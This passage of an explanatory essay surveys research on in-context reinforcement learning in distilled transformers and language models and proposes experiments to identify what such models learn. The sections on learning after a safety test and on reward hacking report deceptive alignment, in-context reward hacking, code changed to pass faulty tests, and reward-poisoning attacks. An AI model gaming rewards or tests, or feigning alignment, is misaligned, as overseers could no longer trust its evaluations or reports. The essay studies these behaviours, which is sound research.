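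An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program, including the Q-network together with its learning rule. A transformer is limited to the computations that fixed weights allow, so it would have to reproduce in its activations what the Q-network does through millions of weight updates, each building on earlier ones. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out where those updates lead is to carry them out on real weights, which would no longer be imitation learning. He accepts that in-context learning can imitate a small number of updates.

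The hand-built networks for temporal-difference learning have a similar limit, since the number of layers caps the length of a chain of dependent updates. One commenter argued more generally that a transformer with D layers can carry out at most on the order of D steps of gradient descent, however long its context. The commenter concluded that the limit Byrnes had found applies to transformers rather than to imitation, and that a network with the right kind of recurrent memory could in principle do better. Byrnes granted that a recurrent state of a billion numbers could hold another network's weights, but he strongly doubted that training would ever find such a solution in practice.

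Others replied that a language model can write notes to itself. Each word it writes becomes input to its first layer, so a long text allows a long chain of reasoning. Reinforcement learning could also teach the model to write notes that its early layers can easily use.

Byrnes answered with another thought experiment, in which a language model that has never seen linear algebra gets a shelf of textbooks on it in its context. For each word it produces, the model has one pass through its layers to make sense of unfamiliar ideas that depend on one another. He argued that writing notes wouldn't help, because they would only add more textbook material to the context. He predicted that the model would fail, but noted that nobody had run the experiment. His main opponent thought that a good enough explanation might exist, and that the model could write many explanations and learn to notice which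 ones worked.

The one-layer network that Xie, Chandra and colleagues analysed gives some support to the note-writing reply, although its notes are exact vectors instead of words. The grid experiments are inconclusive on this point because the transformers output only their moves and the tasks involved no ideas that build on one another.

Byrnes is also harsh about research on algorithm distillation, which he thinks fails to distinguish between learning from a teacher and learning how to learn. If you watch a friend take 20 tries to beat the boss in a video game, then beat it yourself in two, you have learned how to beat that boss, but you haven't necessarily become a better learner. Byrnes wanted to see a student discover strategies that its teacher had never shown. A commenter offered an example from another paper, but withdrew it after realising that the teacher had probably trained for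 longer than the graph showed.

The comparison fits DeepMind's speed results well, because the transformer had seen thousands of solved tasks from the same family. It fits the bandits less well, because knowing the answers to earlier bandits doesn't reveal which machine is best in a new one. Another commenter reported a small experiment in which a recurrent network trained to imitate UCB for 50 steps kept learning successfully up to step 100. That is twice as long as its training runs, but far short of millions of steps.

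### Language models and Marks's forecast

Sam Marks had made a related forecast in the discussion of *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*. He expected anything resembling in-context reinforcement learning to add only "a rounding error" to the capabilities that come from ordinary training. When a reader later asked whether longer context windows had changed his mind, he said they hadn't. He thought extra computation at test time might matter a lot, as in OpenAI's reasoning model o1, but he didn't expect in-context reinforcement learning to be an especially efficient way to use it.

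Song, Moeini and colleagues have since tried it with language models in *Reward Is Enough* (2025). They gave a model a numerical reward after each response, then prompted it again with all its earlier responses and rewards in the context. Responses improved as the context grew, and they concluded that reinforcement learning emerges in language models while they are in use. The method still helped when the same model supplied the rewards. These rewards add no outside information, so the model must have been making better use of what it already knew. This could work if it judges answers better than it writes them.

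In experiments by Kwon and colleagues, wrong or missing rewards hardly reduced the improvement, which suggests a different explanation. The result held even when the prompt told the model to explore, to exploit what had worked, or to reason about the rewards. The rewards did affect the models, but only slightly. Both groups found that a language model does better when its earlier attempts are in its context. Kwon and colleagues' controls make it doubtful that reinforcement is the main reason, and suggest that designers of memory for AI agents should worry less about rewards and exploration than about which examples the memory contains.

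This supports Marks's scepticism about reward, at least for language models that receive a list of attempts and scores. It doesn't test his whole forecast, because neither study compares gains from context with gains from training. It also doesn't apply to networks trained specifically to learn from rewards, such as the transformers distilled from UCB.

### Learning after a safety test

Learning during use can be a safety risk whether or not a distilled model is a mesa-optimizer. A reader of the Botvinick post pointed out that if a safety guarantee relies on a system lacking some capability, any ability to learn while in use is a risk, because the system may gain that capability later. The reader added that a system that only recognises tasks from its training could pose the same risk if people misjudge how widely it generalises.

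The grid experiments are a harmless example. An evaluator who watched a distilled model for only one episode of Key-to-Door could conclude that it was bad at the task, yet after enough further episodes the same weights score close to the maximum. Hubinger and colleagues list longer running times and access to more memories among the differences between training and deployment that are very hard to eliminate. For a model that learns in context, a test with a nearly empty context may therefore be a poor guide to its later behaviour.

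Hubinger and colleagues were most concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer pursues the base objective only because it expects its weights to change if it doesn't. They warned that memory across episodes might make this more likely, since it could help a network work out the base objective faster than training corrects the network's own objective. The grid transformers' memory does span several episodes, but it contains only positions, moves and rewards, so they have no information about their own training from which to form such a plan. They were also trained on one narrow family of tasks at a time, which is close to what Hubinger and colleagues suggest for making mesa-optimizers less likely.

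Language models already show a more ordinary failure, in-context reward hacking. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, describes how this can occur when the same model writes and grades answers. The model may start to exploit quirks in its own grading, so its scores rise while its answers drift from the real objective. Improvement from self-generated rewards, like that reported by Song and colleagues, therefore needs to be checked against an independent measure of quality.

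Feedback from outside can also mislead a model. *COBALT* (2026) tested language models on programming problems with some incorrect test cases. The models could edit only their own code, not the tests, and even the latest ones often changed the code to fit the wrong feedback. As in the grids, this behaviour has two explanations. A reward seeker would change the code to pass the test, but a model that trusted its user completely might do the same, because a failed test is also evidence about what the user wants. A test case contains much more information than a single number, which may be why wrong tests misled these models while reversed rewards made little difference to the ones Kwon and colleagues studied.

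Some of the exploitation researchers find in language models probably comes from their training and not from rewards in context. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave identical tool-use tasks to DeepSeek's V3 and to R1-Zero, a version of V3 trained further by reinforcement learning. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), V3 exploited flaws in the tasks 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* considers this strong evidence of a link between such training and reward hacking, while *EvalSafetyGap* calls it suggestive because it covers only one family of models. Algorithm distillation does not train the distilled model by reinforcement learning, so if that model exploited a faulty reward, it would most likely have learned to do so from the agents in its recordings.

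## What experiments would make the evidence stronger?

A result favours one explanation over another only if the two give it different probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the odds between explanations A and B change by the likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(result | A) / P(result | B)

In an example with invented numbers, someone starts with a 20% probability that a Dark Room transformer has learned a reinforcement learning algorithm, 40% that it infers the task and 40% that it follows the goal-copying rule. They then see its average reward rise on new goals. If the probability of such a rise is 95% under each of the first two readings and 90% under the third, the probability of a learned algorithm goes from 20% to 20.4%. Ten more rising curves, even counted as independent evidence, would raise it only to about 24%. All of that gain would come from the goal-copying rule becoming less probable,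 and the odds between a learned algorithm and task inference would stay at 1 to 2.

Suppose the transformer has a 30% chance of also learning a quite different kind of task if it has learned a general algorithm, and a 2% or 1% chance under the other two readings. Starting again from 20%, a success raises the probability of a learned algorithm to 83%. A failure lowers it only to 15%, because a network with a general algorithm could still fail when its inputs look unfamiliar.

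### Histories on which the candidates disagree

Ordinary test runs contain few moments that help show which algorithm a model has learned, because competing algorithms make the same choice most of the time. Wu and colleagues developed a way to find the cases where the algorithms choose differently. They used it on transformers trained by reinforcement learning, but it would work on a distilled model too.

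They first wrote each candidate algorithm as a policy that gives action probabilities after any history. They then generated 200,000 tasks and searched them for histories on which at least two candidates differed by 0.10 or more in total variation distance. From these they kept 4,096, balanced across different kinds of disagreement. They fixed this set before testing the transformers, so they couldn't pick histories that suited a favourite explanation. Finally, they measured the average distance between the transformer's policy π and each candidate μ:

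d(π, μ) = Σᵢ wᵢ TV(π(·|hᵢ), μ(·|hᵢ))

Here hᵢ is a history, the weights wᵢ add up to one, and TV is the total variation distance.

Suppose the transformer is within ε of one candidate and any two candidates are at least Δ apart. Every other candidate is then at least Δ − ε from the transformer. If Δ is greater than 2ε, that distance is more than ε, so the first candidate is the closest. If each measured distance could be wrong by up to ζ, Δ has to exceed 2ε + 2ζ.

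In a useful Dark Room history, the agent would have crossed nearly all of the left half without finding a reward and would now be at the boundary with the right half. An agent that wanders might choose each of the five actions 20% of the time, while one that rules out empty squares might move right 90% of the time and choose each other action 2.5% of the time. The total variation distance between these policies is 0.7. A transformer that moved right 80% of the time and chose each other action 5% of the time would be 0.1 from the second policy and 0.6 from the first. It would clearly match the second, because the two policies are more than twice as far apart as the transformer is from the second. The match would hold even if each measured distance were off by almost 0.25.

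### What different rewards did to the decisions

Wu and colleagues applied the method to the tool task they had also used for distillation, in which an agent requests noisy clues before answering. This time the transformers trained without a teacher. Some received a reward only for the final answer, minus a penalty for the clues they requested. Others received a reward for each clue, based on how much it immediately improved their position.

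The two most important candidates were the Bayesian planner, which evaluates every way of continuing, and a short-sighted rule, which values each clue as if the agent had to answer right after it. On 256 generated tasks, the planner's expected return averaged 0.770 and the short-sighted rule's averaged 0.716.

Transformers trained on the final outcome were closer to the planner (a distance of 0.043) than to the short-sighted rule (0.182). Those trained on one-step rewards were closer to the short-sighted rule (0.047) than to the planner (0.219). In a separate set of 1,024 histories where the planner and the rule selected different actions, the outcome-trained models matched the planner 89% of the time, while the reward-trained models matched it 11% of the time. Wu and colleagues found the same contrast when they fine-tuned a language model on the task in ordinary English.

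By these numbers, the two main candidates meet the separation condition. The planner and the short-sighted rule must be at least 0.182 − 0.043 = 0.139 apart, and the condition requires more than 2 × 0.043 = 0.086. But another candidate, which looks two clues ahead, was only 0.081 from the outcome-trained models. The published distances place it between 0.057 and 0.093 from the full planner, so the guarantee may not apply. The planner was still the closest to these models on average, but Wu and colleagues do not claim the guarantee for their histories.

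They also tested whether the models took future opportunities into account. They raised the number of clues the agent could still buy from two to four, without changing the evidence or the actions available at that moment. The planner's action probabilities shifted by 0.204, the outcome-trained models' by 0.187 and the one-step models' by 0.021. A linear decoder could read the probabilities of the possible answers almost equally well from both kinds of trained model, so they had much the same information about the task but used it differently.

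The method identifies the closest policy on a list, not the internal mechanism, and the list can be incomplete. Adding the two-clue candidate cut the outcome-trained models' margin from 0.139 to 0.038, and a candidate nobody thought of might be closer.

### Predictions for a distilled model

The table gives predictions for each reading without extra assumptions. Adding an assumption, such as that the model imitates the skill level it sees in its context, can make most of the readings fit a result that contradicts their predictions. Before running the test, researchers would therefore need to write down which extra assumptions they allow.

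| Test | Learned reinforcement learning algorithm | Task inference | Goal-copying rule | Bears mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different task family | Improves, if the inputs are familiar enough | Improves little | Returns to the first reward and misses later steps | Learning |
| Goals outside the training region | Learns the new goals | Keeps favouring familiar squares | Returns reliably after a lucky find | Learning |
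| Goal moved midway | Gives up the old goal at roughly the source's pace | Leaves at once if training tasks included moves; otherwise unclear | Keeps returning until the old reward leaves the context | Learning |
| False or reversed rewards | Follows them if they persist | Discounts rewards that no familiar task would give | Follows a single false reward | Learning and objective |
| Random payouts | Averages many rewards | Combines rewards with what was common in training | Settles where it was last lucky | Learning |
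| Same tasks, different source algorithm or learning rate | Explores and improves like its own source | Differs mostly before it has identified the task | Hardly differs after the first reward | Learning and objective |
| Full instead of partial histories | Stays faster than the source only if it has a better method | Loses its speed advantage | Still needs only one reward | Learning |
| Changed internal value or goal | New values change actions and later updates | New goal probabilities redirect the agent | A new location redirects it; values play no part | Learning, search and objective |

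### New kinds of task

Sam Marks said he would change his mind if a model trained on Dark Room could learn in context to collect keys and unlock boxes. He would take this as strong evidence of a mesa-optimizer with a fairly general reinforcement learning algorithm. The result would be strong evidence of learning, but it wouldn't show that the network searches, since a network can revise its estimates from rewards without comparing plans.

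A fairer test would keep the inputs familiar, for example by taking a model trained on Dark Room and testing it on Key-to-Door, which uses the same grid and coordinates. If the model followed the goal-copying rule, it would find the key and then keep going back to it, so it would rarely earn more than one of the two rewards. A model that learned the new task would approach two rewards per episode. Nobody appears to have published this test.

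The closest existing work uses much larger models and different training. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trained language models by reinforcement learning over several episodes of each game, then tested them on 256 mazes and 256 games of the code-breaking puzzle Mastermind, neither of which appeared in this training. The models improved more across episodes than models trained on single episodes. The researchers excluded larger or longer versions of the training games from the tests, because success on those rises so quickly that it is hard to tell adaptation from memory. Distillation studies could adopt the same rule. However, the underlying language models had probably read about mazes and Mastermind, and their further training rewarded success directly, so the result is weak evidence of what distillation alone can do.

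Large task collections have given mixed evidence. When given expert demonstrations on unseen tasks, the decision-pretrained *Vintix II* improved on the earlier distilled model's normalised scores by 63% in the robot-arm collection Meta-World, 17% in two-handed manipulation and 4% in simulated locomotion. But Polubarov and colleagues also tripled the amount of data and roughly tripled the network's size, to 928 million parameters, so the gain can't be attributed to the new training method alone. A model given demonstrations can also do well by imitating them, so the most important scores for judging whether it learns are those from an empty context on unseen tasks, plotted episode by episode.

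### Goals in unfamiliar places

Researchers usually choose held-out goals at random, which leaves most of them surrounded by training goals. Holding out a whole region is a harder test. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon and colleagues describe benchmarks that place goals near the centre in training and near the edge in testing. In one of these, which involves driving a simulated car, earlier models distilled from a safety-constrained learner rarely reached the goal. The failure of histories made with noise, reported in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, also occurred in a grid with this centre-to-edge split.

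A low success rate could mean that the agent failed to find the goal or that it failed to return to it. Researchers could separate the two by placing one rewarded visit to an edge square in the context and then letting the model act. A model that gave high probability only to central goals would drift back towards the centre, while one that followed the goal-copying rule would go straight to the edge square. Researchers should also train on edge goals and test on central ones, since edge goals are farther away and harder to find by chance, which could lower the success rate on its own.

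### A goal that moves

The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* recommends measuring how quickly an agent recovers after a task changes, because success on new tasks that stay the same doesn't show that a model can revise what it has learned. It also suggests bringing old conditions back, since experience that was misleading for a while may then become useful again.

In Dark Room, it would be informative to move the goal after ten successful episodes and measure how long the agent takes to start searching again. If the context holds 80 steps, or four episodes, an agent that follows the goal-copying rule would go to the old square and wait there for four episodes, until the last old reward leaves its context, and then start to wander. With a 160-step context, it should wait about eight episodes. A model that had learned to expect moving goals would leave after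 one unrewarded visit, whatever the length of its context. For a model that had learned only about fixed goals, the history would be impossible under every task in its family, because the same square first gives a reward and then doesn't, so the theory of the ideal predictor doesn't determine what it should do.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, ran a related test on a language model, Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned it with the DQN algorithm to play Frozen Lake, a grid game with hidden holes and a goal. When they changed the map after 30 episodes, the model's performance dropped and then nearly recovered. The recovery is more convincing than the initial improvement because the model was by then choosing all its own actions. In the first 20 episodes, the researchers had gradually replaced random moves with the model's choices, which could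 raise the score by itself. But the training data changed maps every 20 to 40 episodes, so the model had already been trained on such changes. Moving the goal for a model distilled only from fixed-goal histories would be a more useful test for comparing the three readings, but there seems to be no published test of this kind.

### False rewards

Researchers can test whether a model learns from rewards by changing only the rewards in its context and keeping every action and observation the same. Kwon and colleagues did this with a language model that received ten earlier attempts at each programming problem. Adding the true rewards raised the share of answers that repeated the best attempt from 1.8% to 3.0%, and lowered the share that repeated the worst from 3.1% to 2.5%. Both changes are in the direction reinforcement learning predicts, but they are small.

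A decision-pretrained transformer depends much more on rewards. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) trained an attacker to falsify rewards on 40% of steps without changing the real payouts. They measured regret, the expected reward lost by not always choosing the best machine. On bandits with five machines and 500 pulls, the attack raised the transformer's regret from 11.5 to 59.4 and Thompson sampling's from 8.7 to 97.7.

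The transformer lost less in the first problem but more in a second, where the machines' payouts depended on shared features. There its regret rose from 3.4 to 71.4, while LinUCB's rose only from 3.5 to 35.9. So the first result may not show that the transformer discounts payouts that would have been implausible in training, as a task-inferring model should. After further training with falsified rewards, the transformer's regret under attack fell to 24.8 in the first problem and 2.5 in the second, so a model's resistance to false rewards depends heavily on whether it was trained with them.

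Sasnauskas and colleagues also used a five-by-five Dark Room with two goals, worth 1 and 2 points per step. Over 200 steps, the attack reduced the transformer's real reward from 307 to 144, less than it could have earned by staying on the 1-point goal. The drop shows that the transformer responds to rewards in its context, but all three readings predict that.

Adding a single false reward to the context would better distinguish a goal-copying rule from an algorithm that averages rewards. Suppose the context shows ten unrewarded visits to one square and many rewards on another, followed by one false reward on the first. The goal-copying rule would send the agent to the first square, while the averaging algorithm would keep it on the second.

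Reversing the sign of the reward could also give evidence about the objective. If the goal square gave −1 per step and every other square gave 0, an agent that pursued reward would leave the goal square, while one that treated any unusual reward as a marker of the goal would stay. The test works only if training included some negative rewards, since otherwise the model would have had no chance to learn what they mean.

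### Rewards that depend on luck

One payout from a slot machine provides very little information, whereas one success in Dark Room is enough to identify the goal. Ma and colleagues used bandits with average payouts between 0 and 1, and individual payouts varied around those averages with a standard deviation of 0.3. If two machines average 0.5 and 0.6, ranking them after one pull of each gives the wrong order about 41% of the time, compared with about 12% after 25 pulls of each. In the version without interruptions, models distilled from UCB effectively reproduced it on 100 new bandits. Like the original bandit result, this is evidence against the goal-copying rule only in bandits.

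Researchers could add the same uncertainty to Dark Room. One square could give 1 point on half of the steps an agent spends there, and three others could give 1 point on a fifth of them. An agent that tries all four equally often has a 45% chance of getting its first reward from the best square. If it then stays wherever it was first rewarded, it averages about 0.34 points per step, compared with 0.5 for an agent that finds and stays on the best square. A model that had learned to compare averages should come close to 0.5, given enough time and context.

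The training histories would have to include random payouts as well. Otherwise the model might fail only because it had learned to treat one reward as conclusive, which was correct for its training tasks.

### A different teacher for the same tasks

Two source algorithms can solve the same tasks in different ways. For example, one might search a room row by row while another moves at random. Researchers could distill each into an identical transformer, then compare the two transformers on histories where the sources would act differently. If each transformer behaved most like its own source, the differences would have to come from the recorded learning, because the tasks would be the same. The comparison should include histories that already contain a reward, since the goal-copying rule allows the transformers to differ only before a reward appears.

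A simpler experiment would change the learning rate. Moeini and colleagues cite work by Kirsch and colleagues showing that the rate of improvement in the training histories affects how quickly the trained model improves. This result is hard to reconcile with a pure goal-copying rule. One practical limit is that in-context learning can become unstable when the learning histories are too sparse, as *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) reports.

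These studies mostly report average curves, which can hide sudden jumps. If a model trained on slow learners still goes straight to the goal in the episode after its first reward, the slower average must come from its search. If it instead reaches the goal somewhat more often with each episode, it has probably learned something about gradual improvement.

The safety-constrained study could provide a control for this. In the grid, its search-then-expert teacher uses only information that the student also receives, and it is close to the goal-copying rule with a better search. A transformer trained on such a teacher would show how a learned version of the rule behaves, although Kwon and colleagues were trying to reduce costs, not compare mechanisms. Researchers could then check whether an ordinary distilled model behaves differently on the same histories.

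### Showing the model everything

The transformer may learn faster than its source algorithm partly because its context leaves out some of the source's experience. To test this, researchers could train one transformer on every episode from a single actor, using tasks short enough for the whole history to fit in the context, and a second on the same histories with nine out of ten episodes removed. If only the second learned faster than its source, the missing experience would explain the speed advantage.

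A model that followed the goal-copying rule would stay fast in both cases. One that remained faster for another reason might have found a better way to learn, or it might only be smoothing out the source's random mistakes. Testing both models on tasks with random payouts would help distinguish these two explanations, because smoothing a poor estimate would not make it accurate.

Ma and colleagues included a model whose context was longer than the training histories. Without interruptions, it reproduced UCB, as expected when none of the history is hidden from the model, but the experiment did not vary how much experience was missing.

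### Changing the estimates inside the network

Researchers have redirected a Sokoban network by editing its plans, but no one appears to have run a comparable experiment on a distilled reinforcement learner. The Q-learning transformers trained by Wu and colleagues would be a good place to start, because a decoder can already read estimates of the 15 action values from them, and the correct response to an edit is known.

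Because it sometimes chooses at random, the Q-learning teacher takes the action with the highest value 93.3% of the time and each of the other two 3.3%. Suppose the two best actions in the current state have values of 0.50 and 0.40. Raising the second value by 0.05 should change nothing, but raising it by 0.15 should swap the two actions' probabilities. A random disturbance of the same size is unlikely to produce such a precise threshold.

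The edit should also affect later learning. If it raises the highest value in one state by 0.5, the next update for a move into that state should be larger by 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09, where 0.2 is the teacher's step size and 0.9 is its discount. A network that stored the values without using them to learn would fail this second test. Researchers would have to make the edit wherever the network keeps a copy of the value, since an unedited copy could cancel the effect.

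In a navigation model, researchers could change a decoded goal location. If moving it from one corner to another made the agent walk to the new corner from any starting square, the network would be using something like a stored destination. If the network used a table of values, changing one entry would affect only nearby decisions until further updates spread the change. If it used a set of probabilities for the 81 goals, lowering one should raise the influence of the others.

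Such edits could provide evidence of search if the network represents several possible plans and a score for each. The test would need recordings from mazes with two routes to each goal, rather than from open grids. Researchers could gradually lower the internal score of the preferred route and see whether the agent switches when it falls below the other's. They could also check whether the network evaluates a route it has never taken. A switch in behaviour alone would not be enough to show search, since a network can learn a good detour without comparing routes.

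### What the model is trying to get

Testing whether a model pursues reward or copies its source algorithm requires situations where the two lead to different actions, such as the last pull of a bandit. If one machine has paid out in 15 of 25 pulls and another in 2 of 4, the version of UCB that Ma and colleagues used picks the second, even on the last of 100 pulls, when more information is useless. An agent that pursued reward and accounted for this being the last pull would pick the first, which has the higher average.

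Researchers could run this test on existing UCB models, without new training, by constructing complete 99-pull histories that end in such a choice. The other machines' results would have to be poor enough that neither rule would pick them. Picking the second machine would be weak evidence for imitation, because nearly everyone would expect it from a model trained to predict UCB. Consistently picking the first would be more surprising. It would then be worth testing whether the same model also gave up more reward early on than its source did, in order to gain more later.
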